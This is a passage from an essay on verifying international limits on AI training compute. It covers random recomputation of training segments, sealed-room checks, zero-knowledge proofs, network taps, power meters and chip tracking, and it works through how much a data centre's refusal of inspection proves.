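Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. It also might not settle anything, because two honest runs that start from different random weights produce different but equally valid models, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out. Repeating a few steps from a fixed snapshot, by contrast, gives almost the same result every time.

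The company has to keep a lot of data for this. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), one snapshot of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 100 snapshots take up about 81 terabytes. The paper describes this as modest compared with the storage that large data centres already have.

### How many segments to check

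If a share *f* of the segments is false and the inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, each check has a 1 − *f* chance of finding nothing false, so the chance that all *k* checks find nothing is (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 1% of the segments are false and the inspectors check 300, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they catch the company about 95% of the time.

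The length of the run hardly affects this result. In a run of 100,000 segments, 300 checks would repeat only 0.3% of the computation.

Inspectors need far fewer checks to detect a larger lie. In the hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips, the operator logs 6.9 million chip-hours of permitted work in a month and leaves 300,000 unexplained. To hide a forbidden run of 2 million chip-hours that month, the operator would have to invent at least 1.7 million of the logged chip-hours, about a quarter of the log. Eleven checks would have about a 95% chance of exposing that.

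An operator who spread the run over more months would be harder to catch. Over six months, the unexplained hours add up to 1.8 million, so the operator would need to invent only 200,000 more, less than 0.5% of the log. Three hundred checks would catch this about 77% of the time. By the seventh month, the unexplained hours would be enough for the whole run, and every entry in the log could be true. A treaty therefore needs to limit unexplained hours over a year or more, because extra checks on the log would not detect such a run.

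The formula also assumes that every false segment fails when inspectors check it. If half of the false segments would pass, inspectors need 600 checks instead of 300 for the same 95% chance of catching at least one.

A detection rate well below 95% can still deter a government that can't risk exposure. A state with a 50% chance of being caught each month has less than a 2% chance of cheating for six months undetected. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in June 2026, contrasts such a state with hackers who don't care about exposure. The hackers can keep attacking until something works, but a state that wants to remain in a treaty has to stay hidden every time.

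### When honest records do not match

Computers round their numbers, so the order of addition can change a result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and the second 0.4 disappears the same way. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101. Thousands of chips that add numbers in whatever order the numbers arrive will produce slightly different weights each time the run is repeated, and every further training step can widen the difference.

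The simplest remedy is to accept small differences in the recomputed results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes this for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt a model for them. The customer's software recomputes blocks of the work in an enclave, requires an exact match for the input files, and allows a small margin in the numerical results. Widening the margin reduces false alarms but gives a cheat more room to alter the run. If an honest segment fails one time in a thousand, 300 checks produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time.

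Companies can force their chips to work in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slows a model with 7 billion parameters by 1.6–8.2% on eight H100 chips. A fixed order is much harder to enforce with one common way of splitting a large model among chips, because the standard software settings for doing so cut the data rate between the chips by 64–89%.

A third approach imitates the chips' rounding in software, without changing the chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that its method can reproduce the rounding exactly. The paper covers inference (running a finished model), but training involves many more calculations across many more chips.

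False alarms are partly a political problem. Cankaya warns that a treaty would soon collapse if one side treated every technical fault as cheating, but that a cheat could pass off real evidence as a fault if both sides were used to ignoring faults. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand to investigate any mismatch in stages, each revealing a little more, until they can attribute it to error or fraud. A company could fairly insist that the first stage be another rerun, and that nobody read its code unless the rerun also fails to match.

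### Two computers in one room

The procedure needs a computer that both sides trust, and Cankaya doubts that rivals can ever build a chip they both trust. Researchers have hidden a backdoor in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. A review of electronics for nuclear inspections found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

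Cankaya would put two computers in a sealed room on the company's site, one supplied by the company and one by the inspectors. Both receive the same files and repeat the same segment of the training run, and a verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree. A fibre splitter on the outgoing cable gives the company a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The company's equipment also retransmits each signal at a slightly altered time, so the timing cannot carry a hidden message. Both sides need to trust the splitters, but these can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which an expert can examine under a microscope.

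The one remaining leak is that the inspectors' computer could be programmed to give a wrong answer, and the choice of which of 300 checks to spoil would carry about 8 bits of information. If the two sides tolerated one failure a month, leaking a 100-byte description of a training trick would take about eight years.

This arrangement greatly reduces the company's risk, but its secrets still enter a machine that a rival supplied. The company would depend on the walls, the guards and the single outgoing cable to keep them from leaking. It can inspect all of these itself, unlike the chips it already buys.

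### Rules that need someone to read the code

A match means that the declared code, data and starting weights produce the declared result, but it doesn't show what the code is for. An operator could log a language model as a weather forecast, and every segment would match. According to Baker and colleagues, testing for code and data designed to fool a rerun is an unsolved problem.

This matters less for a limit on computation, since the trusted computer can count the calculations in each segment whatever their purpose. A company might still divide one large run into several small ones with different names. The computer could compare each job's starting weights with the other jobs' final weights and report whether any job continued another. It would have to compare the weights themselves rather than their commitments, because changing a single weight would change the commitment.

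A program could also check some rules about data. If a treaty banned a list of virus studies from training data, software in the sealed room could search the data for them and report only whether it found any. A company could disguise the studies, for example by translating them, so the program would need to be good at finding disguised copies, and the company should not know all of its methods.

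Rules about methods are harder to check. Cankaya's example is a promise to keep a model's reasoning in a form that people can read. Checking that means finding out how the training rewards the model, and someone who understands the code probably has to look at it. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could do this in the sealed room, but both governments would have to trust the AI. A human inspector will remember the architecture, so checking such rules puts a real secret at risk, and a referee from a third country is the better answer.

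### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Ana would have to guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

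With a similar but far more complicated method, a company can prove that the weights it committed to produce a certain answer to a certain question. No second computer has to see the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues review what existing systems can do:

- ZKML can prove one answer from a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters in about an hour.
- zkLLM can do the same for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.
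- VeriLoRA can prove one step of fine-tuning, a light form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights, in about 250 seconds on a model with 13 billion parameters.

Kimi K3 is more than 200 times larger than a model with 13 billion parameters, and training a leading model takes millions of steps. Even at VeriLoRA's speed and model size, proving a million steps one after another would take almost eight years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a run takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need more than 11,000 years to prove a run of 2 million chip-hours. Existing systems also prove a simplified version of the calculation, which rounds numbers differently from the chips.

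Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that proving only random samples of the run would avoid this overhead. During training, the company commits to intermediate results at every step, and a device on the network cables independently records the traffic between machines. The inspectors pick a step, and the company reruns it on its own chips and produces a proof that the results agree with the commitments, the hidden code and the recorded traffic. Without the recorded traffic, the company could invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never happened.

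The paper estimates that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run, not counting the work of producing the proofs. The system does not exist yet. The paper lists 13 open problems and expects a proof of concept in about three years, around mid-2029.

The design also leaves out much of what companies now do, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and training runs spread over several data centres. It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, which use only a fraction of their weights for each word. If the design worked, the company's secrets would never leave its own machines, and the company would lose its best remaining objection to a recomputed check. But no inspectorate can offer this yet, so a company that insisted on zero-knowledge proofs today would in effect be refusing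 inspection.

### Watching the cables

Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, and a device behind it hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate. If inspectors later ask about a certain minute, the company has to produce traffic that matches the hashes and show which declared job it came from. Traffic that can't be traced to a declared job would be a sign of hidden work.

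*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for such a gateway. Amodo Design has tested the hashing on a link of 400 gigabits per second. An ordinary server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but not with the smallest packets. A specialised network processor reached only about 162 gigabits per second. The approach would also need roughly one server per link, and data centres are already moving to links of 800 and 1,600 gigabits per second.

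The two fastest methods that Amodo Design tested use a secret key, which causes a problem whoever holds it. If only the inspectorate has the key, the company cannot recompute the codes to check that the device sends nothing else. If the company has it too, it might be able to construct false traffic that gives the same code. The one method without a key reached full speed only with packets of 9,000 bytes. Custom hardware may solve this speed problem. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that stock exchanges already use programmable chips to read traffic at 800 gigabits per second.

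Someone could also hide messages in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers, so the device would need to remove these hidden messages. A tap on the cables between servers also misses the traffic inside each server. The company would expose little, since the codes reveal nothing about the content and their number shows only how busy the link was.

### Electricity and slow links

Power meters provide a cruder check that the log is complete. If chips draw full power when the log lists them as idle, the log is missing something. But the margin of error is wide. Lucid Computing, a start-up that builds verification tools, aims to estimate computing from power to within 10% of benchmarks for the H100 chip. In the data centre with 10,000 chips, a 10% error would be 720,000 chip-hours a month, enough to hide the forbidden run in less than three months.

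Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can reveal a disguised training run. They think the readings would be more useful if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could record the power use of known jobs. But the company would then be showing its code to avoid a more intrusive inspection, when power readings are meant to let inspectors check a run without seeing the code.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Groups of, for example, 128 chips would have fast internal links and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could answer customers' questions, since text needs little bandwidth, but would be useless for a large joint training run. If the chips had to share 1 terabyte of updates at each step over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, one step would take more than two hours, and a million steps about 250 years.

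Inspectors could check these cables without access to any code, so companies would keep their secrets, though they would lose some flexibility. Scher and Thiergart believe the method needs only minor changes to existing technology. It suits a rule that a data centre may only run finished models, but does not help with a declared training run, which needs the fast links. Better methods of training over slow connections would make the method less effective.

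### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could also keep and sign a record of its work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes designs that would count a chip's calculations, record commitments to the data it processed, and show that certain operations did not take place. The necessary security circuits can take up a tiny share of an AI chip's transistors. One design for checking digital signatures needs about 40,000.

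According to the same review, these reporting methods still need research and development. The review found no prototype of one related idea, in which several parties must approve a training run before the chips will start it. Baker and colleagues think on-chip reporting could eventually be the most precise method, but it depends on the chip's manufacturer, and insecure chips already in use might need replacing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing, certifying and installing custom chips for verification would take six to ten years.

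China may be unwilling to trust reports from American chips. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Chips that can report forbidden training runs might also let someone stop permitted ones, a concern unrelated to trade secrets.

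### Prototypes in 2026

Amodo Design is building a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) says companies might one day use such tools to prove, for example, that certain chips only run finished models, that a model in use is the one that passed its tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. It also says that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Companies whose leaders made that request can hardly object in principle to using the resulting tools.

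Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes how the company is installing its equipment on two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, whether their activity fits the declared jobs, and which model they have loaded. The institute's own experts will then attack it. They write the test plan without showing it to Lucid Computing first, and the two sides will publish the results even if the attack succeeds.

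That is a better test than most proposals have had, because the people attacking the system have no stake in its success, but it covers only 16 chips. Lucid Computing writes that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It also cites a progress report by Amodo Design, which found that work on securing recomputation servers and checking installed taps was not on track, and that nobody had begun attacking recomputation systems to test them. These assessments are fairly convincing because both firms would benefit from more optimistic ones.

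The pilots also concentrate on finished models. Comments under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's June paper on the forum LessWrong, call checking finished models and checking training "different beasts" and suggest starting with finished models. The US government considers the tools too immature for an international treaty, according to Free Times. That is a reasonable description of the tools for checking training runs as of late 2026.

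### Chips that nobody declared

Every method above depends on equipment at a site that inspectors know about. If a government trains a model on chips in an undeclared warehouse, the taps, meters and reruns at its declared sites will not detect the training run.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of looking for hidden buildings. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record the chips as they leave the production line and check later that they are still where the owner says. Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which need little new technology but depend on someone knowing about the site and being willing to talk. A chip count closes the largest gap in inspection, and companies have the weakest grounds for resisting it.

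According to War on the Rocks, every additional measure of assurance may expose valuable information. Interviews and code reading do carry this risk, but commitments and chip counts carry much less of it. The table compares the methods, assuming they work as designed.

| Method | Secret protected | Secret still exposed | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitments | Weights, code and data | When the run took place, and roughly how long it was | Usable now; prove little without later checks |
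| Recomputing random segments | Weights, code and data, from the inspectors | Files enter a computer that a rival helped to supply | Pilots under construction; nobody has attacked one to test it |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Weights and data; in the newest design, architecture too | The fact proved, such as a total below the limit | Single answers or fine-tuning steps, up to 13 billion parameters; whole training runs 2029 at the earliest |
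| Network fingerprints | Content of the traffic | How busy each link was | Laboratory tests at 400 gigabits per second |
| Power meters | Weights, code and data | When the chips were busy, and how hard they worked | Meters exist; reliable interpretation does not |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Weights, code and data | Layout of the cabling | Minor changes to existing equipment; no use for checking a declared training run |
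| Chips that report on themselves | Weights, code and data | Whatever the agreed report contains | Research stage; possibly six to ten years for custom chips |
| Inspectors reading code | Weights and most data | Architecture and training methods | Possible now |
| Counting and tracking chips | Everything about the model | Size of the company's computing stock | Possible now, with access to sites and factories |

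## When a refusal has no innocent explanation left

Each method of protecting a company's secrets during an inspection removes a reason to refuse one. Honest owners and cheats may both refuse an open-ended tour, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating. But if a visit would do an honest owner almost no harm, most of the owners who still refuse it will have something other than trade secrets to hide.

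### How much a refusal proves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a treaty covers 1,000 large data centres, that 100 of them have broken its rules, and that 90 of those 100 would refuse inspection. If 40% of the 900 honest sites also refuse, that adds 360 refusals, for a total of 450. A refusal therefore raises the chance that a site has broken the rules from 10% to 20%, but four in five of the sites that refuse are innocent.

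Now suppose protected access persuades all but 2% of the honest owners to accept inspection. The sites that refuse are then 18 honest ones and the same 90 violators. The chance that a refusing site is in violation rises to 90 in 108, or about 83%, even though the violators have not changed their behavior.

In general, let *p* be the chance of a violation before the refusal, *v* the share of violators who refuse, and *h* the share of honest owners who refuse. The chance after a refusal is

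pv / (pv + (1 − p)h)

If the prior probability of a violation is 10% and 90% of violators refuse inspection, a refusal makes a violation more likely than not only if fewer than 10% of compliant developers also refuse. The violators' refusal rate matters much less. If 2% of compliant developers refuse, lowering the violators' rate from 90% to 60% reduces the probability of a violation after a refusal only from 83% to 77%.

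Governments would therefore argue mostly about *h*, the chance that an honest owner would refuse. The accuser would say that an honest owner has nothing to fear, and the host state would say that any sensible company would refuse. Neither could cite past cases. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used their right to request a challenge inspection.

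The two sides could estimate *h* with trial inspections at sites they both know to be innocent. If *h* were 2%, there would be only a 5% chance that 149 owners would all agree, so 149 acceptances would be fairly good evidence that *h* is no higher than 2%. But owners who volunteer for a trial are probably more relaxed about inspectors than those who don't, so the real rate could be higher.

The starting value is also open to dispute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by AI safety researchers, predicts that the United States and China will each assume the other is hiding chips. If only 1% of sites had broken the rules, a site's refusal would raise the chance that it had broken them to about 31%, even with *h* at 2%. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter article on nuclear lessons for AI written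 with James McKeon, warns against worst-case thinking, which governments find harder to avoid as the stakes rise. An inspectorate could guard against it by writing down its reasons for suspicion, such as an odd power reading, before it asks for access, so that it could not raise the starting value later to suit the refusal.

### What would persuade honest owners

Honest owners refuse for different reasons, and each kind of protection wins over only some of them.

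If an owner fears an open-ended search, inspectors can ask a narrow question, such as whether the site used more than 2 million chip-hours for training between March and May. Baker and colleagues observe that a yes-or-no answer leaks the least information, while even a few kilobytes of results could reveal an algorithm. Inspectors can also limit what they examine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests checking only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring.

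The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles limited what inspectors could X-ray, although Panda describes its verification as extremely intrusive. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk that had made a banned missile and still made a permitted one. They could X-ray a shipment only if it was large enough to contain the banned type.

Other owners object to the inspectors themselves. The host can strike names from a list of inspectors, and Scher suggests that a researcher's own country could oversee interviews. He also suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host's consent, could approve search warrants. A host that distrusts the inspectorate might accept a judge it had helped to choose.

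Inspection equipment raises similar worries, which joint testing can reduce. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, so that they could compare methods before relying on them. In 1990 both ratified a treaty limiting the size of tests, which they had signed in 1974. In War on the Rocks, Mark Daley adds that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the system for detecting nuclear tests. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. Joint testing also constrains the inspectorate, which can no longer call a device safe if the owner's experts break it.

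A choice of methods helps with both kinds of objection, because an owner who worries about what inspectors will remember can choose devices instead, or the reverse if it distrusts devices. Baker and colleagues think that each of their six kinds of checking, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others, so a host could reject the one it trusts least. In 2026 the choice is narrower because most of the technical methods are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but cites a judgment that the highest level of assurance, which includes destroying sample hardware to examine it, is not yet feasible.

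The owner should also have to propose an equivalent alternative, since it knows its building better than the inspectors do and, if honest, usually wants the matter settled. A simple test of equivalence is whether a cheat could pass the proposed check. A signed statement of innocence fails this test, because a cheat could easily sign one. Scher describes a stronger version, in which at least five employees from different divisions sign, but a government determined to cheat could probably find five willing people.

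Compensation for leaks matters because inspections can cost even an innocent company money. If one visit in a hundred leaked a secret worth $500 million, each visit would cost the company $5 million on average, and it might refuse for that reason alone. A fund that covered only a small part of the loss would leave the company with most of that reason to refuse.

Owners also worry about falling behind their rivals. If every large developer admits inspectors on the same terms, a leak is still possible, but no company bears the risk alone. The missile treaty gave Soviet inspectors the same rights at a factory in Magna, Utah, that American inspectors had in the Soviet Union. Equal treatment would have removed one of Pfizer's complaints about the Russian visits of the 1990s.

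None of this works without a deadline, because an owner can keep negotiating and never formally refuse. Inspectors waited about five and a half months to take samples at Kalaye Electric. With 10,000 chips, a forbidden run of 2 million chip-hours would take 200 hours, or a little over eight days, so it could finish during a two-week dispute.

### A data centre that turns down every offer

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue between the United States and China has no enforcement or verification mechanisms, so the following case is also invented.

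Suppose the two countries have a treaty requiring them to declare large training runs, and a private company owns a 10,000-chip data centre in one of them. In April the site uses more electricity than its log accounts for. The inspectorate puts the chance of an undeclared run at 10% and asks to visit. The owner refuses, and each day the inspectorate makes a new offer that addresses the last objection.

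The table continues the example of the 1,000 data centres. It assumes that the 90 violators who refuse the first offer also refuse all the others. The numbers of honest owners are guesses.

| Offer | Owner's objection | Honest owners, of 900, who would still refuse | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full visit, with a chip count, the complete log and interviews | The log names customers and shows when the next model is due | 360 | 20% |
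| 2. Chip count and total chip-hours only, with names covered and no interviews | The inspectors come from a rival's country | 170 | 35% |
| 3. Inspectors from third countries, from a list the owner can strike names off | People remember what they see | 90 | 50% |
| 4. Computers repeat sample jobs in a sealed room and report only "match" or "no match" | Nobody has attacked such a system to test it | 80 | 53% |
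| 5. Guaranteed payment for any leak, and the same visit to a rival's site that week | Money cannot make an idea secret again | 45 | 67% |
| 6. Any method the owner proposes, if it would expose an undeclared run | None; the owner sends a statement signed by its chief executive | 18 | 83% |

Inspectors can learn little from the first refusal, because a careful company could make the same objection. They can learn more from the second. A total of chip-hours shows roughly how busy the site was but nothing about the model's design, so an owner who cares only about trade secrets no longer has its best argument for refusing. The owner's new objection, to the inspectors' nationality, is still reasonable.

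After the third refusal, a violation is as likely as not. Inspectors can learn little from a fixed route past covered racks, so the concern about what they will remember is weaker here than in an interview.

Refusing the sealed room adds almost nothing to the suspicion against an owner, because the owner's objection to the technology is accurate. Treating this refusal as seriously as the others would penalise the owner for a valid objection. The same refusal would be stronger grounds for suspicion once experts from both sides had tried to break the system and failed.

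Some honest owners would also turn down the fifth offer. A company whose whole advantage is one unpublished training method might reasonably value that method above any payment. But it would find the sixth offer hard to refuse, since it could choose how to be checked. For example, it could install a meter that both governments' experts had already examined, or have an auditor whom the inspectorate accepts add up the chip-hours. The owner in this case offers only a signature, which a violator could supply as easily.

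The inspectorate asks for a full visit first because the treaty allows it and an owner who accepts saves everyone time. It asks for the owner's proposal last because by then the owner knows what the inspectorate needs to establish and which methods it considers good enough. If the inspectorate asked for proposals at the start, a cheating owner could spend the week suggesting useless methods.

The six offers, at one day each, take less time than the forbidden run would. But the run may have started weeks before the first request, so the owner would have to preserve its logs and storage from the first day.

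The final figure of 83% would be misleading if the inspectorate reached it just by counting refusals. Six refusals are good evidence only if each offer removes a different honest reason for refusing. If none of the offers addresses an honest owner's one reason, that owner will refuse all six, and the sixth refusal adds no more evidence than the second. Some violators would also accept an offer. If half of the 90 did, the figure would fall to 71%, but inspectors would have entered 45 more violators' sites.

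### Reasons that protected access does not remove

#### State secrets

The six offers deal mostly with commercial worries, but the same chips may also serve an intelligence agency. If another 100 honest owners refused every offer because of secret military work, the final figure in the table would fall from 83% to 43%.

One reply is to make governments declare any halls used for military work when they join the treaty. A host could not then claim military work for the first time when inspectors arrived, and the government would have to make the objection in its own name. This would remove some insincere claims, but it would not settle the case that most worries rival governments, where the forbidden training run is itself the military work. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a trade-off between transparency and security in every monitored agreement, and says that the costs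 to security may outweigh a deal's benefits. A government that reaches this conclusion has a good reason to stay out of the treaty, but a weaker one for joining and then closing a site in the name of a company's trade secrets.

The objection is strong enough that an inspectorate should not infer a violation from an honest national security claim alone. It can still respond without guessing what is inside.

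#### Distrust of foreign equipment

A state with no chip industry may be unable to tell whether a monitoring device does more than its makers claim. Daley argues that the inspected side should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, a property he calls filterability. In his words, it is "conjecture" whether this is possible against a determined state.

A state that lacks the technical expertise to check an inspection device has a good reason to refuse it, but a weaker reason to refuse human inspectors. The inspectorate can usually offer a chip count instead. It could also pay for the host's own experts, or let the host send the device to a laboratory of its choice. An inspectorate that insists on its device and then calls the refusal suspicious is treating a poor country's caution as evidence of guilt. If the state refuses both the device and the inspectors, its lack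 of expertise no longer explains the refusal.

#### A company that defies its government

A refusal is mainly evidence about whoever could have allowed the inspection. If a company turns inspectors away while the government asks it to admit them, the refusal may reflect badly on the company without implying that the government is cheating.

If the government's courts might delay a warrant, the international judge Scher suggests would remove part of the problem, provided domestic law recognised the judge's decisions. The inspectorate should also suspect a government that makes little use of its powers, although it should allow for one that is honest but slow, especially the first time. The government may also need a few days to learn who is refusing, because the company could have a foreign owner or a tenant whose contract forbids visitors.

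#### Checks that reveal more than they should

The hardest objection to answer is that better checking can make honest refusals more common. Daley points out that a rival can combine small disclosures. A series of harmless totals could show how often a laboratory runs large experiments. If the rival compared those totals with satellite images, hiring records and power readings, it might also be able to tell when the laboratory's next model is due. The rival can also store what it learns and analyse it years later with better AI.

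In his account, a state that fears such inferences restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic critics use that doubt to demand closer checks, which revive the original fear. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. His example of critics exploiting doubt comes from nuclear testing. An explosion in a large underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal, and opponents of a complete test ban could treat this real but difficult trick as proof that no ban was verifiable. The owner of a data centre could likewise treat any imaginable leak as proof that no inspection can protect its secrets.

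Limiting how much information inspectors receive partly addresses the concern about trade secrets. One yes-or-no answer a month for five years amounts to 60 bits, which could show roughly when an owner exceeded a limit but could not describe a training method. Monthly totals of chip-hours over the same period would reveal much more about the company's schedule. Daley also wants limits on how long inspectors may keep information, and tests of what leaks when they repeat questions or combine the answers with other data. He accepts that some leakage will remain and that no rule for inspectors can bind national intelligence agencies.

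These limits work much better for one question about one month than for years of continuous monitoring. Concern about combined disclosures is therefore a weak reason to refuse to answer the single question. It is a fairly good reason to object to a permanent stream of data, so an owner's refusal to provide such a stream should change the inspectorate's estimate very little until someone has measured the leakage.

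### What to do about a doubtful refusal

Even if 83% of closed sites hide a secret training run, about one in six is innocent, and if only 20% do, four in five are innocent. An inspectorate therefore needs responses that don't accuse the owner of a secret training run. It can report the refusal itself as a breach. According to Panda, IAEA practice likewise treats failure to submit to safeguards as noncompliance.

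Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous findings, in order of severity. The mildest is a request for clarification, ideally through a standing commission in which both sides' experts meet regularly. This suits the first refusal in the example, since the unexplained electricity might have gone to a faulty cooling system. The next is a focused investigation. If the owner has four other data centres, inspectors could check more randomly chosen jobs there and interview more people. A careless owner who refuses would then face more scrutiny without being presumed guilty. The form of closer checking that best protects trade secrets would have the company's own employees examine the disputed records before any inspector did.

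If a refusal remains doubtful after several offers, a temporary pause is probably the best response. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adopts the draft treaty's rule that operators must switch hardware off when checks cannot provide assurance, while inspectors continuously verify that it stays off. As a last resort, the whole site shuts down. This is relatively easy at a large data centre, where the operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. Inspectors could watch a meter on the supply line without seeing any code, data or weights.

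At the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100 chip, pausing 10,000 chips would cost $480,000 a day, or about $6.7 million over two weeks. An honest owner might refuse the pause for that reason alone, so the treaty's compensation fund should pay if the inspectors later find nothing. A pause could also interrupt service to customers, such as a hospital that depends on a model running on the chips. The owner could keep serving them and still prevent a large training run by cutting the fast connections between groups of chips, but at least one inspector would have to enter and check the cables.

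A pause also achieves little if the owner has already finished training the model and copied it elsewhere. Daley makes the same point about late detection, which informs other states too late to warn them. The inspectorate should therefore ask for a pause early, perhaps after the third refusal in the example, when the chance of a violation is about a half and a pause could still help. The owner could end the pause any day by accepting one of the offers.

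If the owner refuses both the pause and all the offers, the other states could suspend some benefits under the treaty. Daley suggests suspending reciprocal market access, and the draft treaty's enforcement measures begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. These measures are still responses to the refusal, and the states could lift them as soon as the site opened to inspectors.

Repeated refusals need a stronger response than each would justify alone. Suppose a state refuses inspections at five sites and gives a plausible reason each time. If honest states refuse 40% of inspections, violators refuse 90%, and the five decisions are independent, an honest state would refuse all five about 1% of the time and a violator about 59%. Starting from a 10% chance of a violation, the five refusals together raise it to about 86%, while one alone would raise it only to 20%. If one cautious ministry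 made all five decisions, they are closer to a single refusal, so the inspectorate would need to find out who decided before combining them. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, so that a state cannot carry out a large violation through a series of ambiguous small ones.
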